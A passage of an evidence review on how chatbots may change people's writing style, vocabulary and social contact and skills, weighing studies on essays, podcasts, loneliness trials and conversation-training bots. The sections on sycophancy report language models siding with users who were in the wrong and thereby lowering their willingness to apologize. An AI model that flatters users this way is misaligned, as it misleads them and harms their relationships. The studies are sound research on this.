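| Online-course essays | 56,878 essays by 3,582 people, 2020–2024 | Average length up from 150 to 230 words; "delve" and "foster" about ten times as frequent; ratio of different words to all words down from 0.617 to 0.577 |
| Master's applications | 7,462 applications with five essays each, 2020–2025 | Large gains in grammar, style and clarity; smaller gains in substance |
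| Statistics reports | 1,619 reports, 2021–2025 | Present participles ("showing", "using") up 0.93 SD; word length up 0.89 SD; "enhance" up from 14 uses to 122 |
| Psychology reports | 4,820 reports by 2,000 students, 2016–2025 | More formal and more positive; no discernible change in grades or feedback |

Longer essays alone could explain the lower ratio of different words to total words, which Leppänen and colleagues interpret as a less varied vocabulary. The ratio usually falls as a text gets longer, because the writer has to repeat "the", "of" and the words for the topic. An online-course essay of average length and average ratio had about 93 different words before ChatGPT and 133 afterwards, counting punctuation marks as words. Colando and colleagues left the measure out of their analysis because it depends so heavily on length. Among the psychology students, the range of vocabulary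 grew, according to *Positive & Polished*, the University of Warwick's summary of Mak and Walasek's study.

Leppänen and colleagues also report that the essays became easier to read, citing a rise in their average Flesch Reading Ease score from 12.7 to 15.3. This is probably a mistake, because with sentences of about 25 words, a score of 12.7 would require an average of two syllables per word, which is very high for student essays. The scores fit the related Flesch-Kincaid scale much better, and on that scale a higher score means a harder text.

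An AI model scored seven aspects of each master's application essay. Isley and colleagues weighted these scores to match admissions officers' judgements, and the combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings. By 2025, international applicants' essays had improved about twice as much in grammar, style and clarity as those of American applicants. The gains remained after the researchers adjusted for applicants' grades, test scores and other characteristics, so stronger applicants probably don't explain them. The smaller gains in substance are harder to attribute to AI, because some of them began before ChatGPT.

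The statistics reports changed most at the beginning and end. Colando and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish older student reports from expert articles and AI text. The average probability it assigned to the older student style fell by 18% for the first fifth of a report and by 19% for the last fifth, but by only 4% for the middle fifth, which mostly covers methods. On the classifier's overall scale, students' style moved closer to that of both experts and AI models. But several features that distinguish expert writing, such as using "is" as the main verb, became rarer. The students therefore seem to have picked up the models' habits, some of which experts share.

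Chatbots very likely caused much of this change. The detector GPTZero flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written in 56% of the 2025 master's applications, although the programme banned AI, and in almost none of those from before ChatGPT. Mak and Walasek also had GPT models rewrite psychology reports from before ChatGPT's release, and the rewritten versions were closer to newer reports in style and tone than the originals were. The students had finished the originals years earlier, so prose can change in this way without any change in the writer's ability.

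### One improved essay, three explanations

Isley and colleagues conclude that AI is weakening the connection between applicants' essays and their "unaided writing ability". The improvement in applicants' grammar scores is an example. An essay got the top score of five if it had at most one surface error, such as a misspelling, and the lowest score if it had 11 or more.

Suppose the typical applicant left six errors in an essay in 2020 and leaves one in 2025. These invented figures show three ways this could happen:

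| | Errors in the applicant's own draft | Errors the chatbot removes | Errors in the submitted essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2025, if skill fell | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2025, if skill stayed the same | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025, if skill grew | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The submitted essay gets five points whether the applicants' skill fell, stayed the same or grew. Their skill might have fallen because they spent three years letting a chatbot correct their work and stopped noticing mistakes. It might have stayed the same if they used a chatbot only for the final check, or grown because they read the corrections and learned from them, much as people in the cover-letter experiments learned from a good rewrite.

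Inferring people's skill from their prose gets harder as chatbots improve. If a chatbot removed every error, the grammar of the final essay wouldn't depend at all on the writer's own grammar. Chatbot use isn't a reliable sign of weak skills either. Among the master's applicants, AI use was about equally common at all levels of verbal score on the GRE, a supervised admissions test.

The GRE also includes a supervised essay, which could help separate the explanations. If GRE essays got worse while application essays improved, that would suggest that applicants had become weaker at writing unaided. Isley and colleagues used applicants' verbal and quantitative scores but not their essay scores. Even with the essay scores, researchers would be comparing different applicants each year, so they could not easily tell whether people had lost skill, whether they had never learned it, or whether a different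 mix of people was applying.

Stable grades don't show that students' skills stayed the same. The University of Warwick suggests that the psychology students' grades held steady because markers still care mainly about reasoning, interpretation and argument. That is plausible, but weaker reasoning from students and better wording from chatbots may have offset each other. Markers may also have raised their standards as polished reports became common. No student disclosed using AI, despite clear guidelines, so markers could not easily have taken it into account.

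### Does the chatbot's style stay with the writer?

If people absorb a chatbot's style, that style should appear in what they later write without help. In the Middlebury experiment, an AI detector found traces of AI in the essays students wrote with assistance, but almost none in the essays they wrote alone a week later.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports, however, that access to AI had little effect on the length, readability or variety of vocabulary of even the first essays, so its results do not show that a measurable change in style faded. Only the pattern that the detector recognizes faded, and it did so after a single session. The experiment can't show whether someone who drafts with ChatGPT every day for a year would lose its style as easily.

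Speech is another test, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that speakers at machine-learning conferences had begun to make more use of words typical of language models, such as "significant". But many people write out their talks in advance, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

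*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this problem by using unscripted podcasts. Its latest version covers 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation, from 2017 to April 2026. To find words that ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models edit texts written by people and checked which words became more common.

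The researchers then estimated how often podcasters would have used each word if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. They compared each word with a **synthetic control**, a combination of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, weighted to match the word's use before the release. For example, if the synthetic control predicts "delve" in 10 of every 1,000 episodes and it occurs in 14, its use is 40% above the prediction.

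Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" occurred in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was only 9% in a sample of all kinds of podcast, and sports podcasters used the word slightly less than predicted. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

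By the final six months of the data, the use of "delve" had fallen to 15% below the prediction in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once people associated it with AI, while newer GPT models also stopped using it so often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels. The psychology students' use of "delve" also rose until 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, so a drop in such words doesn't mean that people are using chatbots less.

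The podcasts can't show whether a speaker picked up a word from ChatGPT, from an article that someone wrote with ChatGPT, or from another podcaster. Yakura and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 496 native English speakers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms for certain things, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

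This is good evidence that people pick up a chatbot's words without meaning to, at least for a few minutes, but it isn't evidence of skill loss. A new word would suggest a loss only if the speaker could no longer find a better one when needed, and someone who says "mug" after the game can still say "cup". The researchers also note that people copy each other's words to a similar extent.

### Variety across writers and ability in one writer

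Some researchers worry more about everyone starting to write alike than about any one writer's ability. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models could erode valuable differences in how people write, see the world and reason.

People's prose can become less varied without anyone becoming a worse writer. If 100 applicants each learn the same effective way to open an essay, every essay may improve while the pile becomes more monotonous to read. People could also all get worse at writing in different ways, and their prose could stay as varied as ever. Measuring how similar their texts are therefore can't replace testing their skill.

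*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) separates changes in prose from changes in skill. The researchers had three language models polish 2,000 Reddit posts and research papers from before ChatGPT, then compared how widely the originals and the rewritten versions varied in linguistic complexity. If the rewritten versions varied less, the prose would have lost variety without the writers losing any skill.

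Variety of words is also different from variety of ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose that language models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. They examined this in the personal statements of 372,793 applicants to four American universities. If they are right, a wider vocabulary, like that of the psychology students, could hide a narrower range of ideas.

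The way people use a chatbot seems to affect how similar their essays are. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people who relied heavily on AI wrote essays that were close to one another in meaning. They also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. Those who only asked for advice or information wrote essays more like those written without AI. Participants chose how much to rely on AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Many of the Middlebury students used ChatGPT mainly for explanations, which may be why their essays did not become more alike.

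The main evidence that uniformity can persist after people stop using a chatbot comes from *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 61 students to think of new uses for everyday objects and to solve product-design problems. Half of the students, chosen at random, used ChatGPT for five days. All the students worked without it the day before, the day after, and a month later, when the task was to list uses for a sponge.

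ChatGPT users produced more creative ideas than the other group while they had access to it. The researchers report that the two groups did equally well once that access ended. But a month later, the former users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 in the other group (1 means identical in meaning). At the start, the averages were 0.35 for the ChatGPT group and 0.36 for the other.

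The paper's conclusion that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run" goes further than its results. The former users' ideas were no worse than the other group's, and one table shows them scoring higher on novelty after a month (p = 0.038). The variety of ideas across the former users does seem to have shrunk.

Even that result is tentative, because it depends on one object and about 30 people in each group, and the average similarity in the group without ChatGPT had varied from 0.30 to 0.48 from day to day. The task involved short lists of ideas, so the result may not apply to prose. The Middlebury students' unaided essays showed no such lasting uniformity.

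## Do chatbots take the place of contact with other people?

The worry about social skills depends on chatbots replacing some contact with other people. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in interviews, surveys and several randomized trials, but nearly all of these studies rely on people's own reports of how much they socialize.

### Two routes to displacement, and a rival view

Suppose Ruth doesn't know how to describe her charity's reserves in a funding application, and she asks ChatGPT instead of the finance officer. She only wanted an answer, but asking the officer would also have led to a short conversation. A chatbot can also replace contact with other people more directly, as when Ruth turns to a companion chatbot instead of a friend after quarrelling with her sister.

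Asking chatbots for help could matter for far more people than seeking companionship from them, because most conversations with general-purpose chatbots aren't social. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

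The opposing view is that people may use the time AI saves them to see friends. Chatbots could also fill hours that people would have spent alone, or help them prepare for a difficult conversation. The same person could lose some contact with others because of a chatbot and gain some elsewhere. If ChatGPT saves Ruth four hours a week, she might spend one more hour with friends and one hour less asking colleagues questions. Her total contact would be unchanged, but more of it would be with people she has chosen and less with people she has to get along with.

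### Asking ChatGPT instead of a classmate

For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that AI was now often an intermediary when they asked classmates for help. One student had never used generative AI, but when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code from ChatGPT. Another said that when students admit they are struggling, someone will probably tell them to ask ChatGPT. Eleven had noticed effects on their learning community, such as isolation, and one said that class group chats had gone quiet.

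The interviews suggest that even people who avoid chatbots can have less contact with other people because their friends use them. The interviews can't show how common this is. The interviewers asked students directly whether AI had affected their contact with peers, and Hou and colleagues call the reported changes anecdotal. One student said AI had made his peers less social but had affected him "only a little bit".

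Course records don't depend on anyone's memory. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026), a report on a large university computing course, gives the number of posts on the course forum and of visits to office hours, when staff answer students' questions. Dividing by enrolment gives these rates:

| Term | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 1.9 | No figure |
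| Autumn 2023 | 2.0 | No figure |
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Students clearly asked for less help in 2025 than before. But forum posts held steady through 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, and office-hour visits rose again in autumn 2025, the first term in which the course allowed language models. The course also began allowing retakes that term, which may have brought some students to office hours. The report makes no causal claim because it had no comparison group.

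Some of the contact lost to chatbots may not have been worth much, since a student misses very little by asking a chatbot instead of a professor when an essay is due. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that one professor whose course had an AI assistant noticed far fewer visits to office hours and emails about course logistics.

*Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) suggests that AI may add to human help without replacing it. Students who felt threatened by asking people for help used AI more, but those who generally avoided seeking help did not use it significantly more than others. However, these are associations between survey answers and can't show whether anyone had begun to ask other people for help less often.

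### Asking it instead of a colleague

Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many said they now went to Claude first with questions they would once have taken to colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how their team worked together.

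One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude but also asked far more questions than before, so they may not have asked colleagues fewer. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week, and now asks 50 in total and takes 80% of them to Claude, still asks colleagues 10.

Anthropic employees reported all of this themselves, answering under their own names to an employer that sells Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that staff with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. It analysed how staff used Claude but did not report how many messages or meetings they had with each other.

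In an experiment on the same question, reported in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 American office workers, all regular AI users, to imagine working on a presentation due that day. In some scenarios the workers had done a task without AI, and in others with it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

Using AI lowered these ratings by 0.24 points on average. The fall was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and smaller for checking a draft (0.26). It was not significant for looking up information or seeking reassurance. Whether the AI had helped with the task or done it also made no significant difference.

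Privacy mattered more, with ratings 0.31 points lower when participants imagined using AI privately than when colleagues could see the exchange in a shared workspace. About half of the AI scenarios were private, so private use would have lowered the ratings by about 0.39 points compared with no AI, and shared use by only about 0.09. Participants explained that a colleague who could see the exchange would already know the background and could tell that they had tried.

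People may not act at work as they say they would in a questionnaire. The comparison also makes a fall likely, because the worker had already had help in the AI scenarios but had managed alone in the others. Someone who had just asked one colleague would presumably also feel less need to ask another.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

Research on leisure and emotional use includes more trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of using the chatbot (typing, speaking to a chatbot with a neutral voice or speaking to one with a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the person's own choice).

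On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study than at the start, and socialized slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether it caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as possible causes.

Random assignment could only show whether one way of using ChatGPT differed from another. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people assigned personal topics slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The paper reports only weak evidence that the expressive voice was better than typing for socializing (p = 0.09).

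Even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT, which was itself affected by the assigned condition. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, while those who typed spent 4.4. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time therefore means comparing average voice users with people who typed more than was typical for their group.

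The most worrying result is that participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialized less at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for their loneliness and socializing at the start. This correlation may mean that longer use caused the difference, but a participant whose partner went away in the second week might also have talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer people. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, too little to replace much socializing.

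ChatGPT's messages give the rival view some support, though they don't show that anyone acted on them. Fang and colleagues used software to classify the messages. Among people who typed, on average about 15% of the messages suggested a social activity and 23% reminded the user of the value of human connection.

### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished did their task more than six days a week on average.

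The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships), or in how they thought the task had affected their dealings with friends and family. The trial is evidence against a large effect in either direction. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small one.

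Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5), but not on day 21. Chatting with Replika may have made them want company more, as the rival view predicts, or it may have left them unsatisfied. Users were asked whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company, so some may have been thinking of Replika when they answered.

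Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more human-like, for example as conscious, reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52). Those who had started out wanting more connection were more likely to see it that way (0.40). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this "may be cause for concern", but people who found Replika more human-like also reported more positive effects.

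These correlations are weak evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like has any effect. Word-game players who saw the games as more human-like also reported bigger effects on their social lives (a correlation of 0.33), so some people may give higher ratings to everything. Seeing Replika as human-like was also not significantly related to scores on the social health questionnaire.

### A year of companion chatbots, and two weeks of texting a stranger

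Three weeks may be too short for a companion chatbot to reduce the time people spend with friends. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person. The association was weak (a standardized coefficient of −0.17, where zero means no association). People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being.

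Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displaced time with other people, but they asked about that time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. People who already had little company may have turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment site.

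In a trial at the University of British Columbia, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting an unfamiliar fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

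Poor chatbot design probably doesn't explain the result. Sam's design draws on principles from relationship science, according to *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), the thesis that reports the trial. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students' mood was better after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. But students were more likely to return the empathy when they were texting a person.

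The trial did not test whether Sam replaced contact with other people, because the researchers supplied the human partners and measured loneliness rather than how much contact students had. Its results do suggest that chatting with Sam instead of writing in a journal would not make a student lonelier, but that a student who chatted with Sam instead of texting a classmate would miss something that made other students less lonely.

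### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can test whether chatbots displace contact in everyday life by taking them away from people who already use them. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new conversations on any device.

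This table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

| Participants' own reports | Difference (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

People who gave up AI reported seeing more of other people, and their working hours did not change significantly. If AI mainly gave people more time for their friends, those who gave it up should have seen less of other people. This is the best evidence so far that everyday use of a chatbot displaces some human contact, though the effect is small.

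The participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so some of the displacement probably comes from asking it for help instead of other people. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 8% of answers mentioned asking people for things they would otherwise have asked AI for. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from their devices, which they might also have gained by giving up other software. The most common answer, at 42%, was that little or nothing had changed.

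Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the two-week group spent significantly more time socializing, but the average difference was not significant. The gap between the groups did grow significantly over the two weeks. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would exaggerate the effect. The researchers report similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, though such adjustments can only use what they knew about the people who left.

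Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up may look for benefits. Two weeks after the trial ended, the two-week group was still less lonely (by 0.16 SD) and reported using AI much less than the other group. But usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference in how much the two groups used ChatGPT. People in the two-week group may have cut back on other AI services, or overstated how much their habits had changed. If they overstated this, they may also have overstated changes in their social lives. A repeat of the trial could check this by counting participants' calls and messages to other people.

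## Do chatbots weaken or train social skills?

The trials of loneliness and socializing did not test how well people deal with others, so they cannot show whether chatbots affect social skill. Most of the direct tests use chatbots that researchers built to teach conversation, and these tests generally show improvement.

### How researchers measure social skill

Loneliness and hours of social contact don't measure social skill. Someone who moves to a new city may see fewer friends and feel lonelier within a week, but will be as good at conversation as before.

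Researchers can measure skill more directly by recording a conversation and having raters count particular behaviours, such as sympathetic responses when the other person mentions a bad day. In a role play, everyone faces the same invented situation, which makes scores easier to compare, though people may behave differently when no real friendship is at risk. Friends or colleagues can also rate a person's skill, but their ratings partly reflect how much they like that person.

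Self-report is the easiest way to measure social skills, but it can be badly wrong. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort characters played by GPT-4o, such as someone who had just lost a job. Afterwards, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much". GPT-4o also rated the conversations, and judged that only 9% of participants had shown understanding effectively.

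The marking may have been strict, but that would not explain why people who rated themselves higher did not score noticeably higher. Questionnaires about their general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the differences in scores. Human readers did tend to agree with the scores, preferring the higher-scoring of two conversations 73% of the time when they were five points apart. Participants' scores ranged from −11 to 12.

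None of the trials of everyday chatbot use described so far scored participants' conversations with other people before and after the trial. Some studies of social skill last for weeks, but they test programs designed to teach it, as *The Validation of Automated Social Skills Training* (Tanaka, Saga and colleagues, 2023) does. It is unclear whether months of ordinary chatbot use make people worse at dealing with others, and the case that they do rests mainly on argument.

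### Fewer occasions to practise

The first argument for erosion, made by Marai and colleagues, is that people who turn to AI get less practice with their peers. How much this matters depends on which conversations they stop having. If Ruth asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing her aunt, she misses a pleasant chat but very little practice at anything difficult. She loses more if she talks through the quarrel with her sister on ChatGPT and then never rings her sister, because that kind of conversation is the hardest to get right.

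Some evidence suggests that sycophantic chatbots make people feel less need to discuss personal problems with those close to them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked them about raising the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18).

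These were expectations, and nobody recorded whether the conversations took place. In a three-week trial by the same researchers, people who used a sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as people who used a neutral one, though they might have discussed their problems less during that time. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that fewer or shallower conversations could affect skills such as taking another person's perspective.

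### A partner who never takes offence

The second argument is that people who get used to a chatbot's endless patience will lose patience with other people and forget how to make up after a quarrel. Ruth, for example, can interrupt ChatGPT, ignore its questions and leave for a week without having to apologize, but her sister would mind all of these. Sycophancy adds to the worry, because a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel gives the user no reason to make up with the other person.

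The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Across these posts and two other sets of prompts, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

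The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

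| Experiment | People | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Own conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After critical replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

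The effect was smallest in the live chat experiment, which most resembles everyday use. Nobody could check who had been in the right in the conflicts participants discussed there. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in the preprint that they deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some participants may have had little to apologize for.

Part of each gap could also come from criticism by the comparison chatbot, since telling people they behaved badly may make them more eager to apologize than they would otherwise have been. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

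Even if flattery caused the whole difference, that difference was in people's willingness to repair a relationship, which is separate from their ability to do it. Someone who sees no reason to apologize may still know how to do it well. The participants answered right after a single exchange, and the researchers did not report whether anyone later made up with the other person. To show skill loss, a study would have to find that people who had been flattered for months apologized badly even when they wanted to apologize.

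Flattery reduced people's willingness to repair a relationship whether the reply was labelled as human or AI, with no significant difference between the two. A friend who always takes Ruth's side could therefore influence her in the same way, although she can consult a chatbot at any hour and it may flatter her more often.

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them, or in intellectual humility, which involves recognizing that one might be wrong.

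In another study of 1,099 people, the same researchers found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. This result makes it more likely that criticism produced some of the difference in the *Science* experiments, though the two teams measured different things. Ruth could also find her friends less satisfying after three weeks of flattery and still deal with them just as well.

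### Letting a chatbot write personal messages

The third argument for erosion is the argument about outsourced essays applied to personal relationships. To write an apology to a sister, a person has to work out what hurt her, admit fault without making excuses and guess how each sentence will sound to her. A person who has ChatGPT write the apology can skip all of this.

Letting a chatbot write the message is tempting because its version may well be better. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which people rated language models' replies to someone in distress as more empathetic than the average person's when they didn't know the source. But recipients feel less heard once they learn that a message came from AI. Ruth's sister might be touched by the apology and then hurt again when she finds out that a chatbot wrote it.

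These studies measure how the recipient feels, not whether the sender's skill suffers. That probably depends on who does the writing, since a person who pastes in a finished message sees an example but doesn't practice. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, some participants received suggestions from an AI coach and then wrote their own replies in the next conversation. Their replies improved, although they reused one of the coach's full example phrases in only 1.3% of conversations. They picked up at least one three-word fragment, such as "it sounds like", in 26%.

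Messages that chatbots write would also be more alike. When the researchers had four language models take the role of comforter, the models' replies scored about 0.18 to 0.20 on a measure of novelty, where zero means identical in meaning to someone else's reply. Replies from a random sample of participants scored about 0.44. As with essays, though, less variety across senders would not mean that any one sender had lost skill.

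A lottery like the one proposed earlier for Ruth's applications could test this by assigning half the group to draft their personal messages with a chatbot. The final disagreement should take place face to face, because a chatbot can help Ruth with her first message to her sister, but Ruth has to respond to her sister's reaction herself if they meet.

### Chatbots that teach conversation

Chatbots can also give people practice they would not otherwise get. A chatbot can act out the same argument five times and explain what went wrong each time, and few people have a friend who will do that.

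In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, each participant spent four minutes comforting each of three AI characters by text. Between conversations, some received feedback from the AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some did both and the rest did neither. The coach advised those it worked with to ask questions, acknowledge feelings and show understanding, and to avoid giving unwanted advice, talking about themselves or dismissing the problem.

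The coach raised scores by 0.98 SD, the videos by 0.55 SD and the combination by 1.26 SD. The videos lasted only a minute and a half in total.

The gain from the coach is probably less impressive than it looks. It was 2.9 points, or about 0.7 of the standard deviation of scores before any training (4.1 points). The researchers write that independent readers would prefer the conversation after training about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to readers' actual choices implies only about 58% for a difference of 2.9 points. In addition, GPT-4o both gave the advice and marked the results using the same six principles, much as in the cover-letter experiments.

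Participants took the test with AI characters within minutes of training, so this experiment can't show whether they would comfort a person any better. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) tested how people dealt with a human being. Their program, also called Rehearsal, uses GPT-4 to play the other side in a conflict and suggests alternatives to what the user writes. It draws on a theory of negotiation that favors discussing what each side wants over relying on threats or appeals to rules.

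All 40 participants had access to a four-minute video and a written summary of the theory. Half, chosen at random, could also practise on three simulated conflicts. Everyone then argued without help in a text chat with a researcher who did not know which of them had practised. The table shows how often participants used each approach in their 10 messages.

| Approach | Practised with Rehearsal | Video and summary only | p |
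|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing what each side wants | 3.0 | 1.5 | < 0.001 |
| Making a concrete proposal | 2.9 | 1.5 | < 0.001 |
| Threatening | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.028 |
| Appealing to rules | About 0 | 0.5 | 0.043 |

The rise in cooperative messages is a firmer result than the differences in threats and appeals to rules, which would not remain significant after a strict correction for the eight approaches Shaikh and colleagues compared. The two groups did not differ significantly on a quiz about the theory, which shows why a knowledge test is also a poor measure of social skill. One participant who had only studied the material said the strategies were "a lot harder to implement" than to read about.

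The trial can't separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of practising, because the comparison group had no one to practise with. *FaciliTrain* (2026) describes a small controlled pilot of a program for learning to lead group discussions, in which people made similar gains in technique whether they received AI feedback or practised by themselves. A pilot could easily miss a modest difference, but this result is a reason not to credit the feedback with every improvement.

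The clearest evidence that gains carry over to conversations with people comes from Noora, a chatbot for autistic people who want to practise responding to others' feelings. Noora makes a remark such as "I'm feeling really tired lately", asks for a reply and then comments on the reply. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which 15 people were assigned to practise on 200 such remarks over four weeks, while 15 others waited.

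Before and after those weeks, each participant had a 20-minute video call with a member of the team. *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) reports that independent raters found the Noora group responded with appropriate empathy 17% of the time before practising and 51% afterwards. The waiting group hardly changed. The gain was large, and it appeared in conversation with a person. But the groups were small, and because none practised with a therapist, the trial can't show whether a chatbot is as good as a human teacher.

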